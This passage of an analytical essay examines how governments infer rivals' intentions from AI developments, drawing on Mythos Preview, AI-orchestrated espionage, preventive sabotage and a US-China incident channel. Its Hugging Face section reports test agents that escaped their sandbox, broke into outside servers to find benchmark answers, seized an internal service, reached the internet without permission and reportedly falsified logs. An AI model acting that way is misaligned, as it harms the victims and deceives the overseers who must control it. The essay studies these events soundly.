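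If a gap of four to seven months held, a Chinese company would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, predicted in June that China would have such a model before the end of the year. Matching Mythos Preview could take longer, because that model was ahead of the trend.

A weaker model can also be the more immediate danger if more people can use it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and helped the testers with exploits and attacks without objecting. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3.

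### How Chinese observers read the announcement

Chinese observers disagreed about Anthropic's motives, but few loudly doubted its claims, according to *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

A pseudonymous writer for GeekPark, a technology outlet, defended the decision as the most conservative way to reveal a dangerous model. A writer for Founder Park, its sister publication for entrepreneurs, was more cynical, arguing that selling access makes money but "collecting protection money makes money too", since a company that has shown what its model can do to software can charge for protecting that software. Cyber Zen Heart, a popular account on AI, thought the restricted release reflected a real concern for safety and a wish to control prices. After the free use ran out, Anthropic planned to charge approved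 customers $25 per million tokens, or word fragments, of input and $125 per million of output.

Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC came closest to describing an attack. Anthropic had given companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft access to the model through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. Chinese companies had no access, although Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the same software. The analysts expected Chinese organisations to take longer to find and patch the flaws, and state-backed hacking against China to become more covert and efficient as such abilities spread. They were mainly describing a weakness in China's position that would exist whatever Anthropic or Washington intended.

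Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing research institute that foreign scholars have long linked to the Ministry of State Security, made the strongest claim about intentions. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) called the organisations with access to Mythos an "exclusive AI club" and saw the club as an attempt to preserve American technological leadership by shutting most countries out. Li concluded that China needed advanced technology of its own. Li also accused the West of containing China and turning AI into a weapon, but did not claim that Washington planned to attack China with Mythos. Li wrote the essay in English for an outlet on Chinese-American relations, so it may be better evidence of what the institute wanted foreigners to hear than of what it told its own government.

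Official statements were less specific. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at China's main economic planning agency, who said in June that China would strengthen prevention and explore cooperation in overseeing AI. In July President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. In the quoted passages, neither man mentions Mythos or accuses the United States of hostile plans. One of ChinaTalk's writers suspected that Xi meant his speech mainly to reassure foreigners, and such statements are easy for any government to make.

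The same article cites a Reuters report of 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. This is a press account of private deliberations, so it is weaker evidence of policy than an announcement. Even if confirmed, it would be hard to interpret, because regulators might want such limits if they feared an American attack, feared criminals, or wanted Chinese companies to keep a commercial advantage.

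### Caution, commerce or preparation for attack

The American decision to withhold Mythos Preview is ambiguous for the same reason. A cautious company would keep a dangerous model away from strangers. A company that wanted high prices might sell it to a few rich customers and advertise its power. An American government preparing to use the model against its rivals would want to keep it from them.

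Suppose, for illustration, that a foreign analyst gives each of these motives the probability in the table of being the main one, then estimates how likely a restricted release would be under each.

| Main motive | Before | Chance of a restricted release | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 50% | 90% | 57% |
| Commerce | 40% | 60% | 31% |
| Preparation for attack | 10% | 95% | 12% |

The restricted release fits preparation for attack better than any other motive, but it raises the probability of that motive by only two percentage points, because a restricted release was also likely under the other motives.

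The publicity is more informative, because a government that planned to attack with the model would usually prefer to keep it secret and would not want the company to help repair the flaws it hoped to exploit. Anthropic announced the model's abilities publicly and reported flaws to the software's maintainers. The maintainers had already patched the OpenBSD flaw and three of those in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, and Chinese users can install those patches too. If the analyst thinks such openness would be 20% likely if the government were preparing to attack and 80% likely under the other motives, the probability of preparation falls from 12% to about 3%.

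IDC's analysts could object that American companies received their warnings first, and that an attacker would want its own side's systems fixed before the enemy's. This is a fair objection, and it makes openness more compatible with an attack. If the analyst raises the probability of openness during preparation for an attack from 20% to 50%, the final probability of such preparation is about 8%, so the announcement still slightly lowers the original estimate.

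### Anthropic and the American government

Anthropic made the decision, so the decision is evidence about American intentions only to the extent that the company and the government act together. In April there was some evidence that they did not, because Anthropic had recently been in open dispute with the Pentagon. ChinaTalk found that some Chinese outlets sympathised with the company partly because of that dispute.

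A company that took orders from the government would be unlikely to quarrel with it in public. An observer who had given a 30% chance that Anthropic was acting on government orders, and who thought the quarrel five times as likely if it was not, should lower that estimate to about 8%. The quarrel is much weaker evidence about the government's capability, because a government can obtain a model from a company it dislikes. Li also lists the American and British governments among the users Anthropic gave access to.

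The relationship between the government and AI developers then changed. In July, ChinaTalk quoted a description of White House policy as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime for frontier models" and attributed the policy to fear of what Mythos could do. If the government can approve or block a release, a later decision to withhold a model is better evidence of American policy than the April decision was. It would still not show whether the government was being cautious or preparing to attack, since a careful government and an aggressive one would both want that power.

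### A fourfold rise in the threat

Mythos Preview could justify much more alarm in Beijing without showing anything new about American aims. Suppose, for illustration, that before April Chinese analysts saw a 20% chance that the United States had an AI system capable of doing serious damage to Chinese infrastructure, and a 10% chance that it would use such a system if it had one. Multiplying the two gives a threat estimate of 2%. If, after the announcement and AISI's tests, they raise the chance that the capability exists to 80% and leave the chance of hostile use at 10%, the threat estimate rises to 8%.

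An analyst who attributed a fourfold increase in danger entirely to hostility would have to raise the chance of hostile use from 10% to 40%. If he then also raised his estimate of the adversary's capability to 80%, he would put the danger at 32%, which is four times too high because he would have counted the same evidence twice.

The rise to 80% is open to question, since AISI's simulated network had no defenders. The new capability might also tempt an opportunist. If that raised the chance of hostile use to 15%, the threat would be 12%. But China can lower the threat by repairing its software, even if its analysts learn nothing more about what Washington wants. If repairs cut the chance of serious damage from 80% to 40%, the threat would fall from 8% to 4%.

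### Why restraint today is weak evidence about tomorrow

Some analysts fear that much more powerful AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest call the worst outcome "trampling", in which a country with that advantage destroys another's sovereignty. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not do this, and identify two problems that make its present conduct a poor guide to its future conduct.

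They call one the power shift problem. The United States behaves as it does now partly because other countries can retaliate, refuse to trade or join its enemies. If AI made it so strong that none of this mattered, its earlier restraint would be weak evidence of what it would do next. Penalties that seem large today could also become trivial. A promise backed by a hundred billion dollars is less convincing if the country making it expects AI to make its economy many times larger.

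The other is the type shift problem. Scholars who model signals usually assume that a state's type stays the same, but governments change and so do the people in them. A president who sincerely wants to leave China alone may lose the next election, or find the temptation harder to resist once dominance is within reach. Nobody now in office has ever held that much power, so their records cannot show how they would use it.

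Suppose China is 90% sure that the current American government would not trample it, but sees a 30% chance that a restrained government will have become aggressive by the time it has the advantage. Its confidence that it will face a restrained government then is 63%. If perfect diplomacy raised the 90% to 99%, the 63% would rise only to 69%. (This ignores the chance that an aggressive government becomes restrained.)

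Both problems apply to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. The decision shows how one company handled a model that could take over a small, undefended network, while courts, customers and rival states could punish misuse. A government with a decisive strategic advantage would be a different kind of actor in a different position.

### The case for striking first

A rival that cannot trust the United States to show restraint in the future may want to stop it from gaining the advantage at all. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, using methods ranging from covert cyberattacks on its AI projects to physical attacks on its data centres. They think the expectation of sabotage can deter such bids, much as the expectation of retaliation deters nuclear attack, and they call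 this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

In *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't* (2025), Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller and two colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, doubt that AI will start a major war. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme on the likelihood of preventive conflict, and Burdette and his colleagues at the low extreme. Patell and Guest also cite studies, including RAND work, on how hard it would be to achieve a decisive strategic advantage. Whoever held it would have to reduce the harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. Against a nuclear power, that requires many difficult technical conditions to hold at once, and nothing AISI tested comes close to achieving it.

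A simple rule from Patell and Guest's model helps to locate the disagreement. The rival should hold back as long as

p ≤ c / V

where p is the probability that it will be trampled if it waits, c is what preventive conflict would cost it and V is what it would lose by being trampled. If war would cost 20 and trampling 100, the rival should attack only when p is above 20%.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States gets it first and a 40% chance that it would then trample its rivals. Multiplying these gives a probability p of 6%, well below the 20% threshold for war. The real threshold is higher, because the rule assumes the attack is certain to work. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping the American programme, the threshold would double to 40%.

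Sabotage would bring the saboteur a smaller loss than war. If that loss were only 2 and sabotage also worked half the time, the threshold would be 4%, and a 6% danger would justify it. The two groups may therefore differ partly because Hendrycks and his co-authors are largely forecasting sabotage and the RAND authors big wars. But if sabotage had a one-in-five chance of starting the war, with its loss of 20, the expected loss would rise from 2 to 6 and the threshold from 4% to 12%, so the rival should hold back. Much of the case for preventive sabotage depends on whether both sides could keep it small.

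### How a country could signal restraint

Patell and Guest show that a government cannot reassure a rival by incurring what Fearon would call a sunk cost. In the example above, suppose that the United States would also lose 20 from war, and that an aggressive American government would gain 100 from dominance. A restrained government would accept a loss of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept a loss of up to 120, because peace would also give it the chance to dominate later. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore deter the restrained one too. Whatever revenue Anthropic gave up by withholding Mythos Preview is a sunk cost, so it should not reassure a suspicious rival.

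A promise works better if breaking it brings a penalty, but in this example the penalty would have to exceed 100. Ordinary damage to a government's reputation is unlikely to be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the country gained from it, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish him. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter whoever is in power when the advantage arrives, and they may value dominance more than the leaders who made the promise did.

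Patell and Guest therefore suggest using several measures together. They think the United States is very unlikely today to accept the last three measures in the table, which are speculative.

| Proposal | How it would reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave | Models would refuse to help with trampling | Developers cannot yet make models obey reliably |
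| Give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action | A president could not act alone as easily | A short or automated attack might fall outside the law |
| Let more of Congress see secret AI weapons programmes | Misuse would be harder to hide | The reform might reveal that such weapons are coming |
| Keep American AI chips in another country and use them remotely | The host could seize or destroy them after an attack | An American government strong enough to dominate might take them back |
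| Build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack | They would be useless for a first strike | Either side might fool the sensors, or build other weapons |
| Make a first strike shut down the attacker's own key systems | Aggression would carry an automatic penalty | A false alarm could disarm an innocent country |

Most of these would also require a rival to verify things that the United States keeps secret. To trust a model that refuses to attack, China would have to know that nobody had altered it and that there was no second model in a hidden data centre. Patell and Guest accept that such inspection methods are still immature.

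Some critics would call any such measure an undeserved concession to adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that its purpose is to protect the United States from a war, and that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability during the Cold War, even when this reduced its ability to win. Their reply is persuasive for measures that give up little, but less so for those that would leave the United States weaker if the rival turned out to be the aggressor. Jervis saw the same difficulty in the spiral model.

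Models like Mythos Preview allow a more modest signal. The United States could encourage companies to warn Chinese software makers of flaws as early as they warn American ones. A government preparing to attack China through those flaws would be reluctant to do this, while a merely cautious one could accept the moderate loss, so the warnings would help China tell which kind it faced. They would not solve the power shift or type shift problem, and Chinese hackers could use them against anyone who was slow to patch.

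Even partial reassurance can be useful. In the earlier example, China saw a 6% danger of being trampled, and sabotage that was sure to stay small was worthwhile if that danger was above 4%. If American measures halved China's estimate of the chance that Washington would misuse a decisive advantage, from 40% to 20%, the danger would fall to 3% and sabotage would no longer be worthwhile.

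## Intrusions by AI agents, 2025–26

Most of the public evidence about Mythos came from simulations and controlled tests. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, have also broken into real organisations. In 2025 they did so because people told them to, but in 2026 some broke in during tests without being told to. A victim may need days to find out whether anyone ordered an intrusion, and only an ordered one is evidence of what a rival government wants.

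### The campaign that Anthropic attributed to China

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used its model Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a handful. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September and named the group behind it GTG-1002. Over ten days Anthropic closed the hackers' accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

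Somebody clearly ordered these attacks. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, but people chose the targets, approved each break-in and decided what data to take. Jacob Klein, the company's threat intelligence lead, said the operation would otherwise have needed about ten people (CyberScoop, *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). Claude's share of the work is therefore useful for estimating the hackers' capabilities but almost no help in judging their employer's intentions.

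It was harder to show who that employer was. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but its report did not explain how it had identified the hackers, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Klein told CyberScoop that the hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that their targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence he could not reveal.

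The office hours are the weakest of these clues, because a private company in the same time zone would work the same hours and an impostor could copy them. The overlap with earlier groups is better evidence, if investigators identified those groups correctly.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% chance that Beijing sponsored the hackers, a 5% chance that they were impostors trying to look Chinese and a 45% chance that they were somebody else. The analyst then finds three independent clues, each three times as likely from a Beijing-sponsored group as from somebody else, so together they are 27 times as likely. An impostor would have produced all three as reliably as a Beijing-sponsored group. The probability of Beijing's sponsorship rises to 88%, but the probability of an impostor also rises, from 5% to 9%. More clues that an impostor could copy would hardly reduce the probability of an impostor.

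Outsiders could not check much of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) made the same criticism and noted that government agencies had recently published such traces for another Chinese campaign. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately. Publishing them would have helped defenders and let outside researchers test the claimed overlap with earlier groups, though it would not have proved who gave the orders.

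Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further, accusing people who wanted "regulatory capture" of using dubious studies to scare the public into banning open-source models (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*). Both Anthropic and Meta, which had released open models of its own, had a commercial interest in the subject, but those interests are not evidence about who employed the hackers.

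China denied the charge the next day, as a guilty government would also have done. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), the spokesperson said he was unfamiliar with the details, called such accusations groundless and said China opposed hacking.

Even if Anthropic was right, the campaign revealed little about Chinese intentions. States spy on foreign governments and technology companies whether they want to overturn the international order or keep what they have. American officials had long assumed that China did this, and the new information was mainly about the method.

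Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers had wanted to be caught, so that Beijing could show Washington what they could do. She thought a Chinese state group would normally use a private model, because an American company would probably notice the group's activity. Her view resembles the one in 1950 that the invasion of South Korea was a demonstration of strength, and it has a similar weakness. Anthropic says the hackers tried to hide their purpose, and Beijing then denied everything. The hackers may simply have chosen Claude because it was good at the work.

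Attacks ordered by people continued. In September, Anthropic (2026) described another group that had automated much of its spying on Ukrainian and European military intelligence. The company linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, which others have tied to the Russian state.

### Hugging Face and the Australian health portal

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running on the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. The prototype did most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) called the agents "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

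OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but only inside the test. No person chose Hugging Face as a target. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they reached 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

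| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and shuts it down |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
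| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who did it |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI therefore had warnings for about seven weeks but did not know about the attack itself until a week after it ended. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

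For four days after announcing the intrusion, Hugging Face could not have ruled out a foreign government. It did not know which model the attacker was using, according to SecurityBrief UK, and had reported the intrusion to the police. Its chief scientist, Thomas Wolf, said the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets and ignored anything a human attacker could sell (Tom's Hardware). This made an ordinary criminal less likely, but a spy might also want cybersecurity data. One of Wolf's colleagues told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but that would also be true of a careful spy.

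After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But the two companies were already partners, based in the same country and subject to the same courts. Their first published accounts differed on how the agents had got in, and two hostile governments might have taken such a difference as proof of a lie.

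An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. According to VOA, Australia disclosed this only after the Hugging Face attack became public. Little is known outside the company and the Australian government, but the episode shows that an agent can get into a government's systems without being ordered to. Health records are useful to foreign spies, so the portal would have looked like a natural target for them.

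Other companies have had similar accidents. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests, and LB.ua reports the same of Google. OpenAI also found that in some training runs it had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in ways it had not intended. More such accidents are therefore likely unless companies change how they train and contain their models.

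The first official responses came mainly from American states. In August the Alabama attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and attorneys general elsewhere asked it to preserve documents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach. According to ChinaTalk, a newspaper published by China's Ministry of Science and Technology ran a long report on 29 August that drew on the published investigations and the Western press. In the passage ChinaTalk describes, the newspaper treated the attack as a warning about unsafe AI and did not accuse Washington of planning it.

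### How accidents weaken the inference

Since 2026, an analyst who finds a skilled intruder in a government network can no longer safely assume that a person sent it there.

Suppose that AI agents from a rival country carry out six serious intrusions a year, and that somebody ordered all six. An analyst can then infer that somebody ordered any new intrusion. If the country's agents also start to carry out six accidental intrusions a year, the analyst's estimate, before considering other evidence, that somebody ordered a new one should fall to a half, even though the rival government has not changed its behaviour.

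Accidents also make an intrusion weaker evidence of the rival's aims. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 25% chance that the rival is preparing for conflict, and that it would order 12 intrusions a year if it were preparing and four if it were not, which gives the same average of six. Without accidents, the likelihood ratio for a single intrusion is 12 to 4, or 3, and the probability of preparation rises to 50%. With six accidents a year in either case, the ratio is 18 to 10, or 1.8, and the probability rises only to about 38%. Kim Il Sung's ability to attack without orders weakened the inference about Moscow's aims in the same way.

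All these figures assume that the analyst knows which country the agents came from. Generous, Cook and Pruet, who work with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that AI may make this impossible to establish with confidence. They point out that a potential aggressor is deterred only if it expects to be caught. They add that threats might not work at all on a powerful AI outside human control, because it may not care about punishment.

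The Hugging Face case differs from that second problem because OpenAI owned the computers and could switch the agents off. A foreign government could not have deterred the agents, but it could have threatened OpenAI or the US government, and a company that expects to be penalized for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Threats of retaliation can still be useful when nobody ordered the attack, but punishing an accident as if it were an act of war could start the conflict that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

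### When a government claims an accident

Now that AI agents are known to break into systems by accident, a government that ordered an attack has a believable excuse. In 2014 Russia denied that the soldiers in Crimea were its own, but a government whose AI agents were found in a foreign power station's computers could admit that they came from its country and say that a company's test had gone wrong.

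China already has reason to doubt such an explanation from Washington. In March 2026 a Chinese journalist asked about reports that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about automating reconnaissance of China's power grids, to find flaws it could exploit in a conflict. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). If American AI agents had entered a Chinese grid in July instead of Hugging Face, OpenAI's explanation would have been much harder to believe, even though it would still have been true.

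The choice of target is usually the first evidence available. Suppose that 40% of ordered intrusions hit a ministry or an arms manufacturer, but only 5% of accidental ones do. If the two kinds are equally common, an intrusion into either has an 89% chance of having been ordered. If a site holding the answers to AI tests attracts 20% of accidental intrusions and 2% of ordered ones, an intrusion there has only a 9% chance of having been ordered. The Medicare case is a reason not to set the 5% much lower. An attacker who knows this reasoning can also start with an innocent-looking target and move on from there.

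Early notice from a government can be better evidence that it did not order an intrusion, particularly when the victim has not yet noticed anything. Reporting an espionage operation ends the access it gained, so an ordered campaign would rarely begin with a warning. Notice is weaker evidence in cases of sabotage, because a government can apologise a minute after causing a blackout and still have done the damage it wanted.

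Silence is much weaker evidence than a warning, since the other government may not know what has happened. Suppose it would give prompt notice of 30% of accidents and 5% of ordered attacks. If the victim starts from even odds, silence raises the probability that the attack was ordered only to 58%. If the other government required its companies to report accidents immediately, and passed on 80% of them, silence would raise the probability to 83% and a warning would lower it to 6%. A domestic reporting rule therefore makes both a government's silence and its warnings more informative.

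But if victims believe warnings, governments that order attacks will start to send them. If they did so in 60% of cases, the probability that a government ordered the attack would still be 43% after a warning, hardly lower than before. To be useful evidence, a warning therefore has to come with something the victim can check.

The developer's logs, which show what its agents did and what instructions they received, may be the best evidence of whether an intrusion was an accident. Hugging Face, the victim, recorded more than 17,000 events itself. A government that wanted to fake an accident would have to invent instructions and reasoning for its agents that fitted every event the victim had recorded, including those it did not know the victim had seen. This would be hard to do quickly, but not impossible. VOA mentions a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying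 logs. Records from the victim and an independent service are therefore more useful than a single set from the developer.

Outside investigators can help, depending on what they are allowed to see. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse the agents' behaviour, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Their work is good evidence about the attack, but it could not show what managers had known in May and June, the period that matters for judging whether the company was careless. The review also took until late August, and a government in a crisis might have to decide within hours.

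A refusal to share logs is weak evidence of guilt. The logs could reveal how a secret model works and what weaknesses it has found in other people's software, so an innocent government might well withhold them from a rival.

Compensation is evidence of an accident only if it is large enough, since a government that has stolen secrets worth 100 would gladly pay 10 to have the theft treated as an accident. It would be more reluctant to give up the means of repeating the attack. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and restricted access to it. A foreign government would want to verify this itself, since the company could have kept a copy running elsewhere.

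None of this evidence shows whether a government took advantage of an accident. A government that did not order an intrusion might still have kept the stolen data. The evidence also does not excuse a country whose companies keep having accidents after repeated warnings. Its neighbours are right to think it dangerous even if it has no hostile plans.

### The US–China incident channel

American and Chinese officials had discussed an emergency line for AI well before the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea to a meeting near San Francisco in 2023. At talks in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said China naturally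 saw American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024, however, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration showed little interest at first. Officials told the newspaper in May 2026 that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had revived the idea. The Hugging Face attack came two months later and gave negotiators a real example of the kind of incident they had in mind.

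On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met a team led by Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to LB.ua, Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. After President Trump's summit with President Xi later that week, the White House announced an incident channel, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and another high-level exchange by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026)).

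China described the talks less warmly than the United States did. Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's September report *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Reuters reported that the Americans said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese said only that they valued Washington's use of it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The difference over the name may be trivial, but without an agreed text, either government can later say it promised less than the other remembers.

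The most important detail is what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the victim had been Chinese, the Hugging Face attack would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would produce more warnings and let each side learn what the other's accidents normally look like, but it would also require each to admit many embarrassing failures to a rival.

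Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents. Without that, the channel would have been of little use in July, because Washington could not have warned anyone about an attack that OpenAI had not yet noticed.

The evidence available by mid-November indicated that the channel was still being built. Bessent said that month that the two countries "are establishing" it and expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). On 17 November the next talks were still due, and public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought relations between the two countries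 might not allow much more than the September results.

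## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Of the eleven events below, six were attacks that governments or their agents probably ordered, one was the break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody ordered, and four were demonstrations. "Closed" means the government concerned has not opened its internal records, so outsiders cannot check what it intended. The last column is a judgement about which theory best describes how observers reacted.

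| Event | Kind | Who was surprised | What it helped to distinguish | How far estimates of intentions moved | What later records showed | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prague, 1939 | Attack | Chamberlain; Halifax and Vansittart much less | Uniting German speakers from dominating Europe | Far for Chamberlain, little for those already alarmed | Hitler ordered preparations three weeks after Munich | Jervis, on evidence that arrives all at once |
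| Korea, 1950 | Attack by an ally | American officials | A Moscow that would allow open aggression from one that would not | Far | Kim asked for the war; Stalin agreed when he thought the US would stay out | Mercer, on explaining unwelcome acts by character |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Demonstration | The public; the government much less | Strong Soviet rockets from weak ones | Hardly at all | The Soviet Union deployed only four launchers for its first ICBM | Mearsheimer, since the Gaither panel assumed hostile aims |
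| Afghanistan, 1979 | Attack | Carter and most analysts | Expansion from rescue of a client, but weakly | Far for Carter, little for Brzezinski or Vance | Soviet leaders feared losing Afghanistan; no sign of a plan for the Gulf | Yarhi-Milo, on selective attention |
| Crimea, 2014 | Attack | Most Western observers | Very little, since fear, improvisation and empire all fitted | Somewhat, towards "opportunist" | Closed | None clearly |
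| AlphaGo, 2016–17 | Demonstration | Chinese officers, among many others | Fast progress in AI from slow | No recorded change | Closed | Mearsheimer, since officers already saw an adversary |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Attack | France, Germany and Ukraine, but not the US or Britain | Limited aims from control of Kyiv | Little in Washington, which had already revised; probably more in Paris and Berlin | Closed | Fearon and Kydd, on costly acts |
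| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Demonstration | American investors and politicians | Chinese companies that could keep up from ones that could not | Mostly louder claims from people already alarmed | Closed | Jervis, on fitting evidence to belief |
| Spying with Claude, 2025 | Attack | Anthropic | Almost nothing about aims, since most states spy | No recorded change | Closed | None clearly |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Demonstration | Officials in Washington and Beijing | Faster progress in hacking from slower | Little in China's public statements | Closed | Too early to say |
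| Hugging Face, 2026 | Intrusion that nobody ordered | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Accident from attack, once OpenAI came forward | No recorded change | No person chose the target, according to OpenAI | None, since no state acted |

No theory fits all the cases well. Mearsheimer's fits two of the demonstrations, but only because an observer who already thinks a rival is hostile has little to revise. His theory also implies that a government should learn little about its rival's aims from an attack, but Chamberlain, Truman's advisers and Carter all thought they had learned a great deal.

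### Attacks usually reveal more than demonstrations

The largest recorded changes in estimates of a rival's aims followed the attacks on Prague, South Korea and Afghanistan. An attacker chooses a victim and accepts a risk, and both choices depend on what it wants. A rocket or a clever program is weaker evidence of a country's aims, because the country may have built it for many other reasons.

The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 is an exception. It was a larger operation than the invasion of Afghanistan, but it gave Western governments little new information about Soviet aims.

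The comparison between attacks and demonstrations is also flawed, because governments launched the five invasions in the table, while companies built AlphaGo, R1 and Mythos Preview. Sputnik and the Soviet atomic test of 1949 are the only state demonstrations among the cases. Some of the apparent difference between attacks and demonstrations may therefore be a difference between governments and companies. If a government unveiled an AI weapon built in secret, that might reveal more about its aims than a border skirmish would.

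### From one country to the whole world

In 1950 the invasion of South Korea led American officials to think Moscow might be planning war in Europe or Iran. In 1980 Carter saw the Soviet occupation of Kabul as a step towards the Persian Gulf. Soviet leaders reasoned the same way. Stalin took South Korean border raids as a sign of American plans, and Andropov thought Amin might be working with Washington. The available records support none of these conclusions.

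But Lord Halifax made a similar inference in March 1939, when he concluded from the German occupation of Prague that Hitler sought world domination, and he was much nearer the truth than Chamberlain had been. He had better grounds for his inference because the occupation contradicted a prediction that Chamberlain had put on record a year earlier. There was no such prediction for Korea. George found that even afterwards officials did not agree on what the Soviet Union would do if its aims were purely regional.

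After Russia seized Crimea, Western governments inferred too little about Putin's intentions, the opposite of the mistake made after Korea and Afghanistan. An analyst who had learned from those earlier cases to distrust broad inferences about an adversary's intentions would have been poorly prepared for Russia's march on Kyiv.

### When an event confirms what people already thought

People who already feared a rival usually said that the event had proved them right, as the Committee on the Present Danger did after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Marc Andreessen did after the release of DeepSeek's R1. This can be reasonable, since an attack should make a worried observer somewhat more worried. But if an attack is evidence of hostility, its absence must also be evidence against hostility.

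Suppose an official is 80% sure that a rival is expansionist. He thinks the chance of an attack in any year is 10% if the rival is expansionist and 2.5% if it is not. An attack should raise his estimate to 94%, and a quiet year should lower it by a little over one percentage point. Ten quiet years should lower it from 80% to about 64%. If he is still at 80% after those ten years, he has been counting only the evidence that supports his view.

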